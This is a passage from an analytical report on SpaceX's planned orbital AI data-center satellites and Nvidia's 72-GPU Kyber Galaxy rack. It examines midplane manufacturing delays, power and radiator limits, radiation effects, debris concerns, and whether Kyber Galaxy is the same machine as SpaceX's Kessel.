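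In early July, SemiAnalysis reported on X that Kyber had slipped by more than 12 months, from 2027 to 2028, mainly because the midplane was hard to manufacture. Nvidia had prepared a fallback, the NVL72x2, which put two ordinary racks back to back and connected them with copper. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia abandoned it because cloud companies disliked the odd design and the extra work of running it. This left Nvidia with "no proven solution" for linking more than 72 Rubin Ultra packages in 2027.

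Nvidia responded on 6 July with one sentence, "Our roadmap is intact." It did not reply when Tom's Hardware asked whether this meant the original roadmap or one it had already revised. Two articles in the trade newspaper Digitimes, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) and *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026), took the statement as a denial. Tu's sources among Taiwanese suppliers thought a delay would do little harm to Nvidia's wider business anyway. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) notes that on 15 July Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin machines but did not address the reports about Kyber.

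The matter was still unsettled on November 26, when 钛媒体 wrote that Nvidia had not confirmed any delay. The dispute does not affect the racks Nvidia is selling in 2026, because they use cables.

Kyber's problems suggest that Kessel may run into trouble too, but this evidence is not fully independent because most of it also comes from SemiAnalysis. The Jefferies note raised the same problem two weeks earlier. If the two firms are right, SpaceX has picked a part that Nvidia could not get made on schedule, despite having far more influence over suppliers. 马 sees Kessel as an attempt to keep the midplane and shrink it until manufacturers can make it. SemiAnalysis considers it an open question whether even a smaller midplane can go into real use, and it has not reported that any manufacturer has delivered working boards.

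### What SpaceX would gain and what it would risk

The clearest gain is in assembly. Workers would no longer have to install and check thousands of cable connections between trays, because the wiring would arrive finished inside the board. The board would also save weight and space. 龙 reports that cables would have added more than 30% to Kyber's weight. The saving in Kessel would probably be smaller, because it has half as many connections. Even so, compactness matters a lot in a satellite, and Nvidia is aiming to make Kyber Galaxy a third of the ground rack's size and weight, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

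A midplane also has fewer parts that can work loose, because a trace inside a board can't sag, rub against its neighbor or pull out of its socket. A signal in Kessel would still pass through one connector when it leaves the compute tray and another when it enters the switch tray, as it does in the NVL72. Lockwood estimated that Kyber's 2025 prototype had more than 10,000 pins on each side of each midplane, over 87,000 in the rack, and worried that some would bend when people pushed the trays in.

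Cost is probably a disadvantage of the board. ServerNews doubts that replacing cables will make the rack cheaper to produce, and thinks the project pays off only if SpaceX's savings on cables and from buying other parts itself cover the price of the midplane. Circuit boards are also in short supply. 钛媒体 cites an industry association's figures for September 2026, when orders for circuit boards were up 56% on the year before and shipments only 13%. Boards with many layers took 16 to 20 weeks or longer to deliver, and the association did not expect the shortage to ease much until the middle of 2028. A batch of failed midplanes could therefore hold up finished trays for months.

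One damaged pair would matter little if the system can run without it, because it carries only a seventy-second of one GPU's traffic. A cracked board or a crushed connector is more serious. A technician can replace a faulty cable cartridge without disturbing the rest of the wiring, but a midplane holds all the connections between the trays, so replacing it means stopping the rack and pulling every tray off both sides. In a data center, that repair is expensive and takes hours. On a satellite, nobody would be there to make it, so the same fault could permanently disable all 72 GPUs.

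## What power, heat and radiation in orbit require of the hardware

How much electricity a 72-GPU rack would get in orbit, and how much heat the rack could give off, depend on the design of SpaceX's Starmind AI1 satellite. According to the published figures, AI1 can supply less power than the ground version of the rack uses.

### The AI1 satellite

Musk presented AI1 in a video on 8 June 2026, three days before SpaceX was due to price its IPO. The main figures also appear on SpaceX's *Starmind* web page. AI1 supplies its computer with 150 kilowatts at peak and 120 on average. Unfolded, it is 70 meters wide, slightly more than a Boeing 747, and 20 meters tall. SpaceX also states that it delivers 70 kilowatts per ton, which implies a weight of 1.7 tons if the figure refers to average power and 2.1 tons if it refers to peak power. That weight has to include the solar panels, radiators and thrusters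 as well as the computer.

The solar array produces 150 kilowatts at 250 watts per square meter, according to Quartz (2026), so it must cover about 600 square meters. At peak, the computer would use all of that power, leaving none for pumps, lasers or thrusters. Batteries could cover short peaks, but 120 kilowatts is a better estimate of the power reliably available to the computer.

Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* reports that AI1 has up to 110 square meters of pumped-liquid radiators. The satellite also has spare pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids. It would fly at about 600 kilometers in a sun-synchronous orbit, which passes near the poles and keeps the same angle to the Sun all year. If the orbit follows the line between day and night, the satellite would be in sunlight nearly all the time. It would send its results by laser to the Starlink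 network, which would pass them to the ground.

SpaceX is building a factory in Bastrop, Texas, and says it could turn out thousands of these satellites, starting as soon as late 2027.

### A license for up to a million satellites

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the radio links of American satellites. It invited public comment on SpaceX's January application (FCC, 2026) and approved the application on 25 November. According to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026), SpaceX must deploy one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. It must also report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed and removed from service, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*.

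The license covers six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 kilometers, and the satellites would be 70 to 75 meters across (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026). SpaceX can't yet use the four bands above 600 kilometers because it still has to give the FCC a plan for dealing with debris (GeekRadar, *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit*, 2026). AI1's planned altitude is right at that boundary, so the first satellites may be able to fly without the plan. They would orbit just below several Canadian satellites (Boucher, *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*, 2026).

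### Less power than on the ground

In its guide for data-center planners, Nvidia allows 227 kilowatts for a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack at MaxP, the highest power setting for the GPUs. The server maker Supermicro uses the same figure to size its cooling equipment in its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. Trade accounts also mention operating profiles of 187 and 156 kilowatts, but the support for these is weaker. The 187 figure appears in a blog, Manish AI, and Nvidia's datasheet for the rack gives no power figure.

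Nvidia's product page makes the lower profiles plausible. It describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 180 kilowatts for every 72 GPUs. That power also has to run the site's network and cooling, so the average 72-GPU rack there must draw less than 180 kilowatts.

If the ratings and SpaceX's figures both hold, a full NVL72 in AI1 must run below its lowest ground profile. That profile draws 156 kilowatts, while the satellite supplies at most 150 and averages 120, about half the 227-kilowatt rating. This is an inference from separate documents that neither company has confirmed, and Kyber Galaxy's power draw is still unknown.

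The satellite's figures may also be out of date. In June, Musk compared AI1 to a rack of Nvidia's previous-generation chips, which draws about 140 kilowatts. SpaceX announced the design with Rubin chips two months later, and its web page still describes the satellite as open to any chip supplier. The only newer figure is a width of up to 75 meters, from the November reports. If the solar array grew in proportion, it would produce about 160 kilowatts, which would barely change the result.

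Cutting a chip's power reduces its speed by a smaller proportion. A chip's power depends on its clock speed and the square of its voltage, and a slower clock allows a lower voltage. In the ideal case, power falls with the cube of the speed, so a rack on 53% of its maximum power would keep about 81% of its speed. Real chips lose more speed because some of their power use doesn't depend on the clock. Still, Nvidia recommends something similar on the ground, where it says operators can fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power supply by managing power more closely.

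The cut in power to each GPU would be substantial, though. At the 1,800 watts per GPU that Nvidia assumes for its four-GPU system, 72 GPUs would draw 130 kilowatts, more than AI1's average supply. If the CPUs, switches and power converters used 30 kilowatts (an invented figure), each GPU would get 1,250 watts, about 30% less than Nvidia assumes.

A four-GPU module like Space-1 is much easier to power. About 29 square meters of the type of solar array AI1 uses would let its GPUs run at full speed. A rack needs about the same power whether it uses a midplane or cables, although the chips may need slightly stronger transmitters if the midplane weakens signals more than cables do.

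Many of the later satellites would also regularly lose sunlight. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a March filing with the FCC, gives a sample layout in which half of the satellites fly in orbits tilted only about 30 degrees from the equator. These satellites would spend roughly a fifth to a third of every orbit in the Earth's shadow. To run a 120-kilowatt computer through 35 minutes of shadow without pausing it, a satellite would need at least 70 kilowatt-hours of batteries, about as much as an electric car holds.

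### How large the radiators must be

On the ground, water carries a rack's heat outdoors, where it passes into the air. A satellite can lose heat only as infrared radiation, and the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the amount:

P = εσT⁴A

P is the power radiated in watts, A is the radiating area in square meters and T is the surface temperature in kelvins. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε is 1 for a perfect radiator and about 0.9 for a good coating.

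At 330 kelvins, or 57 °C, one square meter of surface radiates 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 330⁴, or about 605 watts. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so each square meter of panel sheds 1.21 kilowatts. A 150-kilowatt computer therefore needs 124 square meters of panel, and a 227-kilowatt one needs 188.

Because temperature enters to the fourth power, slightly hotter radiators can be much smaller.

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per m² of panel | Area for 120 kW | Area for 150 kW | Area for 227 kW |
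|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 0.83 kW | 145 m² | 181 m² | 275 m² |
| 318 K (45 °C) | 1.04 kW | 115 m² | 144 m² | 218 m² |
| 330 K (57 °C) | 1.21 kW | 99 m² | 124 m² | 188 m² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 1.53 kW | 78 m² | 98 m² | 148 m² |
| 370 K (97 °C) | 1.91 kW | 63 m² | 78 m² | 119 m² |

The chips limit how hot the radiators can get. Nvidia designed the NVL72 for cooling water that enters at 45 °C, so the liquid must cool to about that temperature before it returns to the rack. The liquid leaves the rack hotter, and the radiator's average temperature is between the liquid's entry and exit temperatures.

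AI1's 110 square meters fit this rather well. To shed 120 kilowatts, they would have to average 48 °C, close to what the ground rack's cooling allows. At 150 kilowatts the average rises to 67 °C, which might be acceptable for short peaks. At 227 it would be 104 °C, too hot for this kind of cooling. The radiators therefore suggest the same thing as the solar array, that SpaceX designed AI1 for a computer of 120 to 150 kilowatts. (All of this assumes that SpaceX counted each panel once. If the 110 square meters include both faces, the radiators would have to average 109 °C even at 120 kilowatts.)

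The calculation so far leaves out heat from the Earth and the Sun. The Earth gives off about 240 watts of infrared per square meter, and a radiator at 600 kilometers would absorb roughly 100 to 180 watts per square meter of panel, depending on which way it faces. This raises the radiator area needed to reject 150 kilowatts at 330 kelvins from 124 square meters to between 136 and 145. Direct sunlight carries about 1,360 watts per square meter, so the radiator panels should be edge-on to the Sun. Even a white coating that absorbs only a fifth of sunlight would take in another 270 watts per square meter on a sunlit face, and more as it darkens with age.

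Critics often point to the International Space Station, whose main cooling system sheds about 70 kilowatts with 422 square meters of radiators and cost up to $500 million, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Tom's Hardware. At peak, AI1 would have to shed about eight times as much heat per square meter. Temperature explains part of the difference, because the station's coolant is close to freezing and the formula gives AI1's hotter panels a bit more than twice the output. The remaining factor of three or four would have to come from better orientation and smaller safety margins.

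Musk has answered such doubts by saying that "SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space" and pointing to more than 10,000 Starlink satellites. The fleet is good evidence that SpaceX can build reliable satellites in large numbers, but each one handles only a small fraction as much heat as AI1.

SpaceX also claims that radiating heat into space cuts the power needed for cooling by an order of magnitude, because a satellite needs no chillers or fans. That is plausible, since the cooling system has little more than pumps to run. But Nvidia notes that ground operators can also do without chillers for much of the year if their racks accept 45 °C water, so the advantage over a modern site in a cool place is smaller.

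A small module is also easier to cool. Its four GPUs need about six square meters of radiator panel at 330 kelvins, and heat could reach the panel through metal or sealed heat pipes without a pump. A 72-GPU rack needs pumped liquid, and a leak could shut down the whole rack. A midplane doesn't reduce the heat, and it may complicate the plumbing because coolant has to reach trays on both sides of the board.

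### What radiation does to chips

Radiation harms electronics in two ways. Over time, it builds up charge in a chip's insulating layers until the transistors no longer switch properly. Engineers measure the accumulated exposure as total dose, in rads. Radiation can also cause harm suddenly, when one energetic particle leaves a trail of charge through a circuit. Such a single-event effect may flip a bit in memory, crash the processor or cause latch-up, in which an unintended path through the chip carries a heavy current until the power is cut, and which can destroy the chip.

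The traditional remedy is radiation-hardened chips, and Starlink satellites carry some. But these chips are expensive and several manufacturing generations behind ordinary ones, and *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute (2026)* rules them out for affordable AI in orbit. Data-center chips will have to rely on shielding and software instead.

The best public evidence that they can comes from Google, whose engineers tested its Trillium TPU, an AI chip, in a proton beam and reported the results in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025). They expected a chip in a sun-synchronous orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum, to receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 over five years. The most sensitive part was the high-bandwidth memory, the stacked type that Rubin also uses. It began to show irregularities at about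 2,000 rads, nearly three times the five-year dose. No chip failed permanently from total dose, even at 15,000 rads.

Sudden errors were more of a concern. The TPU produced a silent error, a wrong result without any warning, about once every 17 rads, which would be about nine times a year in orbit. Google estimated that at one request per second, about one in three million requests would fail, a rate it considered very low for inference. The computer that controlled the TPU also crashed or rebooted about once per 450 rads because of its CPU and about once per 400 rads because of its memory.

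Nobody knows whether Rubin behaves the same way, and Nvidia does not appear to have published a radiation test of it. If each chip had the rates Google measured, the size of the machine would matter a lot:

| | 4 GPUs and 2 CPUs | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | One every 10 days | One every 14 hours |
| Crashes or reboots | One every 8 or 9 months | One every 2 weeks |

The rates per GPU are the same in both columns, but errors spread differently. When one model runs across all 72 GPUs, a crash in a single tray can interrupt every request in progress. Eighteen separate modules would have as many crashes in total, but each crash would interrupt only the work on that module.

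Software can limit the damage. *AI Infrastructure in Space (2026)* recommends several layers of protection, including memory that corrects its own errors, repeating critical calculations on other hardware and saving progress regularly. All of these use some of the computer's power or time. An operator could leave some errors uncorrected in a chatbot, where an occasional wrong word may not matter much, but would have to be stricter with a satellite that steers itself.

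The evidence is still limited. *Space-CIM (2026)* calls the Google results promising but adds no test of its own. It also notes that the H100 already in orbit has run small training jobs, which shows that such a GPU can work there but not that it will last five years. For Nvidia's smaller hardware, *Space AI (2025)* cites a total-dose test of the Jetson Nano, a relative of the Jetson Orin. The Nano kept working under moderate radiation, but its performance declined noticeably.

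The radiation dose also depends on altitude. It rises between 600 and 1,000 kilometers because the Earth's inner radiation belt begins there. About half of the satellites in SpaceX's sample layout would fly above 940 kilometers, where Google's estimate of 750 rads would be too low.

Shielding is one requirement that favors a rack over smaller boxes. Ten millimeters of aluminum weighs 27 kilograms per square meter. Covering an ordinary rack, which has a surface of about nine square meters, would take about 240 kilograms, or a little over 3 kilograms per GPU. A four-GPU box measuring 50 by 50 by 20 centimeters would need about 24 kilograms, or 6 per GPU. A more compact rack needs a lighter shield, so a midplane helps if it brings the trays closer together. Otherwise a midplane has no advantage over cables here, since neither contains transistors that radiation could upset.

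### Launch, vacuum and the lack of repair

During launch, the rocket's engines and their noise shake everything on board for several minutes. Circuit boards bend, which can crack solder joints, and connector pins rub against each other until their plating wears off. Large boards bend further because they vibrate at lower frequencies. For a given thickness, a board twice as long and wide vibrates at a quarter of the frequency. Kessel's 84-layer midplane would be thick, which stiffens it, but it would also have heavy trays plugged into both sides. Engineers would have to bolt the trays to the frame so that the connectors don't carry their weight.

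Cables tolerate movement better than a board does, so a midplane helps only if its frame is stiff enough. A four-GPU module is much easier to secure because its board is small.

In a vacuum, plastics, glues and resins release vapor (outgassing), which can settle on solar cells, radiators or the lenses of laser links and make them less effective. The usual test heats a sample to 125 °C in a vacuum for 24 hours. The sample passes if it loses no more than 1% of its mass and no more than 0.1% condenses on a cold plate. A rack contains far more of these materials than a module. A midplane replaces cable insulation with a large amount of laminate, which could release more or less vapor depending on the resin. Kessel's reported M10 laminate is probably too new to have flown in space.

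Nvidia's ground rack already suits a vacuum in one respect, because its trays have no fans and liquid carries away all the heat. In orbit, small parts that lose some heat to still air on the ground would need a metal path to the liquid.

Being unable to make repairs may be the hardest problem for a large machine. Suppose each of the rack's 18 compute trays has a 2% chance of failing permanently in a year (an invented figure). The chance that all of them still work after five years is 0.98⁹⁰, or about 16%, and on average between one and two would fail. The rack can still be useful if the other trays keep working without them. On the ground, technicians can swap a switch tray while the rack runs, and Nvidia says software can route data around faults. In orbit, the software could still reroute data, but nobody could swap the tray.

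A single four-GPU module would have a 90% chance of lasting five years at the same failure rate, but if it failed there would be no other trays to take over. A rack therefore withstands failures in individual trays better, but a failure in anything the trays share, such as the coolant or the midplane, puts the whole machine at risk. The midplane is hard to duplicate, although engineers can add a second pump.

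### Doubts about cost, timing and debris

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called orbital data centers "ridiculous". He competes with Musk in AI, so he isn't neutral, but the costs do look difficult. At SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton, each kilowatt of computing requires about 14 kilograms in orbit. Launching that would cost $14,300 at $1,000 per kilogram. On the ground, the electricity to run one kilowatt of computing for five years costs about $3,500 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Launch prices would have to fall to around $245 per kilogram for the savings on electricity to cover the launch alone.

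Those prices are assumptions, and the comparison omits the cost of the satellite and, on the ground, of buildings and grid connections. Still, it shows why Musk ties the economics to a fully reusable Starship. SpaceX also argues that computing capacity can be added faster in orbit, because new power sources on Earth are increasingly hard to find. This is its stronger argument, since a company that can't get a grid connection for years may accept a higher price.

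The schedule is just as uncertain. SpaceX plans the first launch for late 2027, but the FCC has given it until 2033 to deploy a single satellite. In the license proceedings, Amazon called the plan speculative and unlikely to happen. SpaceX replied that Amazon had missed its own deployment targets while SpaceX had launched over 10,000 satellites. Nvidia has been more cautious about the engineering, as Huang's March remarks on cooling showed.

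Amazon, Blue Origin and Viasat, which compete with SpaceX, warned about crowding and collisions. NASA, which is not a competitor, also asked about debris, the disposal of old satellites and the effect on launches. In its reply, SpaceX calculated that its satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometers. That figure is correct for the 1,544 orbital planes in its sample layout if each is a tube one kilometer across. But the share of space occupied is a poor measure of collision risk, because the satellites would be concentrated in a few narrow bands. In one of the sun-synchronous planes, 11,131 satellites would share a single ring, about four kilometers apart, and each would pass a given point half a second after the one ahead.

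Satellites in a ring move together and pose little danger to each other while their thrusters work, so the risk comes from the ones that fail. SpaceX has a strong record, reporting only one inactive satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation, and it plans to check new satellites at low altitude before raising them. But if one in a thousand failed, a full constellation would include a thousand uncontrolled objects, each with a very large solar array. SpaceX promised detailed collision analyses once the satellite's design was further along.

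A million satellites, each lasting five years, would also mean an unprecedented number of re-entries, about 550 a day. At 2.1 tons per satellite, that is almost 1,200 tons of material a day. SpaceX says it will build the constellation in phases, measure the effect on the atmosphere and adjust its plans if necessary.

Smith reports that the Secure World Foundation, a group that works on space sustainability, called for a thorough technical review of such constellations, including their effect on the atmosphere. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval. SpaceX aims to make its satellites too faint to see with the naked eye. The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. Pultarova (2026) reports in *Pollution and collision risks* that opponents in the United States and abroad are looking for ways to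 overturn the license.

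## Kyber Galaxy and whether it is Kessel

Kyber Galaxy is Nvidia's 72-GPU rack rebuilt for a satellite. Nvidia announced it on 1 December 2026, three weeks after SemiAnalysis described SpaceX's Kessel in very similar terms, so the two could be the same machine. No published source appears to link them, not even SemiAnalysis, which is the most likely to know.

### What Nvidia announced

The computer has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, joined by NVLink into one system as in the ground rack. Ian Buck told journalists the space version was about three times smaller and lighter than the ground racks, according to a Reuters report relayed by Voltgrid News. Reuters gave the weight as about half a metric ton, and Buck called the size typical for a commercial satellite payload.

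Nvidia was more careful in writing. Its technical post from the same day (Nvidia, 2026) gives a third of the ground rack's mass and volume as a target, so half a ton may be the weight of a design rather than a finished machine. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) interprets the targets as covering only the computer, not the solar arrays, radiators and communications equipment around it. TechSpot says it is unclear what the half ton includes.

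If Kyber Galaxy is only the computer, the rest of the satellite has to be very light. Kyber Galaxy would account for a quarter or slightly more of the 1.7 to 2.1 tons that SpaceX's figures imply for AI1. The remaining 1.2 to 1.6 tons would have to include about 600 square meters of solar array and 110 of radiators, which allows roughly two kilograms per square meter before counting batteries, lasers and thrusters. SpaceX published its figures months before Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, and the satellite may have become heavier since.

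Nvidia also says the orbital version has the same "compute density" as the ground rack in a third of the size, according to Voltgrid News. Nvidia presumably means the same amount of computing, because fitting the same number of GPUs into a third of the volume would triple the density.

Voltgrid News and TechSpot list other features from the release that address the main demands of orbit. Liquid loops carry heat from the chips to radiators that stay folded during launch and open in space. The materials release little vapor in a vacuum. Nvidia also promises radiation tolerance and recovery from single-event upsets such as flipped bits, but GeekRadar points out that a customer would need to know how often the computer has to stop.

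CNBC and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Develops Orbital Kyber Galaxy System for SpaceX’s 2027 Launch* (2026) both list 32 CPUs instead of 36. Nvidia's figure of 36 is almost certainly right, because with one CPU for every two GPUs, 32 would be enough for only 64 GPUs. EconoTimes also compares the system's size with that of a Kyber rack, which has twice as many GPUs, whereas Nvidia compares it with the ordinary NVL72.

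Nvidia lists performance of up to 3.6 exaflops per satellite in its 4-bit format. An exaflop is a thousand petaflops, so this is 50 petaflops for each of the 72 GPUs, the same peak that Nvidia lists for a Rubin GPU on the ground with sparsity. Without sparsity, the total would be about 2.5 exaflops. AI1's average power supply is only about half of what the ground rack can draw, so the chips could probably not sustain their peak speed for long.

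### What Nvidia left out

Nvidia has given no price or power draw. Without a power figure, nobody outside the two companies can tell whether Nvidia has redesigned the computer to use less power or expects it to run slower. GeekRadar also found no figure for sustained performance in the design notes.

The schedule is vague too. Voltgrid News notes that the release gives no launch date and that the year 2027 became public through Reuters and CNBC. Nvidia's blog account of the event also gives 2027 as a target, according to GeekRadar. TechSpot reports that the release includes a warning that Nvidia will offer features on a "when-and-if-available" basis. This is standard legal language, but it means Nvidia has not committed to a delivery date.

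TechSpot adds that Nvidia has named no customer except SpaceX. The accounts of the announcement also don't give the number of computers SpaceX will take or the company that will assemble them. Those details would make it much easier to tell whether Kyber Galaxy is the rack that SemiAnalysis described.

### A payload for SpaceX and a design for others

In a Starmind satellite, Kyber Galaxy would be the payload, the equipment that does the satellite's job. Tom's Hardware reported in June that SpaceX had designed AI1 to carry an interchangeable chip payload. The computer and the spacecraft are therefore separate products, even if the two companies now develop them together.

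Buck named the two uses that Nvidia gives for orbital data centers in general: serving AI models to users on Earth and processing satellite data in orbit. TechSpot finds the second more concrete, but that use hardly explains the size of the machine. GeekRadar mentions that the European Space Agency's Φsat-2 satellite already identifies cloud-covered images on board, without anything like 72 data-center GPUs.

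Kyber Galaxy is also meant for companies besides SpaceX. In its release, Nvidia says the collaboration will establish a reference architecture for space-qualified systems, which is a design that other companies can build on. Nvidia already works this way on the ground, where suppliers of racks, power equipment and cooling follow its MGX reference architecture. With the space version, a satellite company could start from a computer that Nvidia and SpaceX had already adapted for orbit. It could also keep its existing programs, because Nvidia is extending CUDA, its programming platform for GPUs, to the orbital systems.

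The usefulness of the reference architecture will depend on what the two companies put into it. A drawing of the trays and a list of approved materials would save another company some work. SpaceX's knowledge of large radiators or of surviving a launch would save far more, but SpaceX has little reason to share that with competitors. Nvidia speaks of the architecture in the future tense and has not said which parts it will cover. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) says that Nvidia's platform will go into SpaceX's satellites and "potentially" into other AI spacecraft.

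### What this means for Space-1

Nvidia now has a large computer for orbit at the top of its range and the small Jetson computers at the bottom. Nvidia says in its technical post, as on its rewritten web page, that Kyber Galaxy brings the performance of both the NVL72 and the four-GPU NVL4 to orbit. This makes it a little more likely that the Space-1 module has become the small version. But Nvidia gives the weight, volume and speed only for the 72-GPU version.

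At 50 petaflops per GPU, four GPUs reach 0.2 exaflops, an eighteenth of the large system's peak. Some of the companies on Nvidia's March list may need even less. Planet, for instance, already flies Jetson AGX Orin on its Pelican satellites and plans to use Jetson Thor on the next generation, called Owl, according to the summary of Nvidia's technical post.

### Whether Kyber Galaxy has a midplane

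A circuit board between the trays, called a midplane, distinguishes Kessel from an ordinary NVL72, so it matters whether Kyber Galaxy has one too. In the release, Nvidia calls the system "cableless", which doesn't prove that it has a midplane, though many readers took it as a sign of one. The word can also describe the inside of the ground rack's trays, as it does in the subtitle of the article by Chu and colleagues.

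The technical post is better evidence. Its summary says that a "cableless NVLink midplane" connects the 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. An AI model wrote that summary, and Nvidia warns that such summaries may be incomplete, but GeekRadar's more detailed account of the post agrees. It reports that a midplane links 18 compute trays and nine switch trays without cables, replacing the cable spine of the ground rack. Both descriptions rely on the same post, but Nvidia published it, so Kyber Galaxy very probably has a midplane.

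A single chassis of the ground Kyber rack also has up to 18 compute trays and a midplane, according to Nvidia and SiliconANGLE (2025). Kyber Galaxy apparently combines the chips of the current NVL72 with the wiring of one such chassis, and Nvidia may have named it after the wiring.

The midplane also exposes Kyber Galaxy to the manufacturing problems that have reportedly delayed Kyber. A launch in 2027 is still possible, because supplying a first satellite is much easier than equipping data centers with thousands of racks. The satellite needs only one good board and perhaps a few spares, which a manufacturer could supply even if it had to scrap half its boards.

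### The two systems side by side

| | Kessel | Kyber Galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs | 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs |
| Trays | 18 compute, 9 switch | 18 compute, 9 switch |
| Interconnect | NVLink through a midplane with 84 layers of M10 laminate | NVLink through a midplane; no layer count or laminate grade known |
| Place of use | Ground and orbit | Low Earth orbit |
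| Designer | SpaceX | Nvidia and SpaceX together |
| Buyer of components | SpaceX buys the chips from Nvidia and chooses more of the other parts itself | Not stated |
| Who else may have it | Nobody named | Other space companies, through the reference architecture |
| Source of the information | A SemiAnalysis post, which Tom's Hardware and others relay | Nvidia, with a statement from Musk |

The shared midplane is stronger evidence that Kyber Galaxy is Kessel than the matching numbers of chips and trays. Both systems start from the ordinary NVL72, which has no midplane. It does have the same numbers of chips and trays, and any engineer who adapted it would probably keep them.

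### One system under two names

Kessel may have been SpaceX's code name for the computer that Nvidia later presented as Kyber Galaxy. The timing fits, because the optimized NVL72 for Starmind that Tom's Hardware reported in August must have been in development when SemiAnalysis described Kessel. It would also be odd for SpaceX to develop two 72-GPU computers with midplanes for its own satellites, one alone and one with Nvidia.

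The different designers in the table are only weak evidence that Kyber Galaxy and Kessel are different products. SemiAnalysis tracks component suppliers, and a supplier that received a request from SpaceX would naturally think of the rack as SpaceX's. Nvidia had good reason to put its own name on the product it announced. Both accounts could describe the same collaboration.

Kessel's use on the ground is harder to reconcile with the idea that it is Kyber Galaxy. Tom's Hardware wrote that Kessel was only "in part" for orbital data centers, and ServerNews called them one possible purpose. Nvidia describes Kyber Galaxy only as a computer for orbit. A data center on the ground would pay extra for materials that release little vapor, which it doesn't need, and for radiation protection, most of which it doesn't need. If SpaceX designed its own rack, it would also be surprising for Nvidia to offer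 that design to other space companies as a reference architecture a few weeks later, unless SpaceX had agreed to this in return for Nvidia's help.

(Both names come from *Star Wars*, in which Kessel is a planet and kyber crystals power lightsabers. This is a weak clue at best. SpaceX named its Falcon rockets after a *Star Wars* spaceship long before Nvidia had a Kyber rack.)

### An orbital branch of a shared design

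Alternatively, SpaceX and Nvidia could have developed one basic design with separate versions for the ground and orbit. Kessel would then be the name of either the whole project or the ground version, and Kyber Galaxy would be the satellite version. Both would use the same chips and the same general wiring. The ground version would use cooling water from the building, while the orbital version would have radiators, tougher electronics and more compact packaging.

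This explanation accounts for the most evidence. It explains Kessel's use in two places without assuming that SpaceX is paying for two unrelated midplanes. It also makes economic sense, because an 84-layer board is expensive to develop, and a large number of ground racks could spread that cost further than a few early satellites. SpaceX would also find faults more cheaply in a data center, where technicians can open the rack, than in orbit.

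The two versions may have less to share than this suggests. The connectors on a midplane have to line up with the trays, so if Nvidia made the trays smaller or moved them closer together to reach a third of the volume, the orbital version would need its own board. The two versions might then share the wiring plan, the laminate and the manufacturer, but not the finished part. SemiAnalysis described Kessel as a single rack for both ground and orbit and did not mention separate versions. Nobody at either company has spoken of a shared design, so the case for one depends entirely on how well the idea fits the known facts.

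### Two separate projects

Alternatively, Kessel and Kyber Galaxy may have little to do with each other. SpaceX has reasons unrelated to satellites to want its own rack on the ground, such as simpler assembly and more choice over parts. Nvidia had been working on midplanes for its Kyber rack since at least March 2025 and could have based Kyber Galaxy on that work, with SpaceX contributing its knowledge of spacecraft but no part of Kessel. This would fit Musk's statement in the release, in which he credits SpaceX with "spacecraft engineering" and Nvidia with accelerated computing.

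The main objection is that SemiAnalysis said Kessel was for orbit as well. If that was right, SpaceX was developing two computers of the same size for the same job. A large company might do this for a while as insurance, or because different teams had started at different times. SpaceX might also have planned to fly Kessel, then changed its mind once the work with Nvidia was going well, and either kept Kessel as a rack for the ground or dropped it altogether. The December announcement doesn't rule this out.

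A shared design seems the most likely of the three, though not by a wide margin. It may differ from a single system under two names mostly in what people call it. If SpaceX builds a ground version with the same trays and nearly the same board, people will disagree about whether to call it the same rack.

Details of Kyber Galaxy's midplane would be the most useful evidence of whether it is Kessel. M10 laminate was so new in 2026 that two unrelated projects would be very unlikely to both use an 84-layer board made of it. A different layer count would be weaker evidence, because a more compact version might need a different board anyway. Knowing who orders the boards would also help. If SpaceX buys them for both its satellites and its data centers, the two systems are probably branches of one project. Separate orders from Nvidia and SpaceX to different manufacturers would suggest separate projects.

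## What SpaceX would buy from Nvidia and what it would take in-house

The stage at which a customer takes over production from Nvidia determines who orders the boards. Most customers take over late and receive a nearly complete computer. According to SemiAnalysis's November post, SpaceX wants to take over much earlier with Kessel, when the chips are finished but not yet mounted on a board.

### From chip package to rack

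The server industry numbers the stages of assembly. At level 6 (L6), a factory has soldered the chips and other components onto a circuit board. At L10 the boards are in a finished tray, and at L11 the trays are in a rack. A GPU package on its own comes before L6.

Nvidia designs the Vera Rubin chips and boards, but contract manufacturers do the assembly. Chu and colleagues name Wistron and Foxconn as the main suppliers at L6. The most important product at that level is the board with two GPUs and one CPU, which Nvidia calls Strata. At L10, only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron have automated lines for the compute tray. Smaller server makers can order trays from those companies or assemble them by hand. Various server makers then assemble the final rack.

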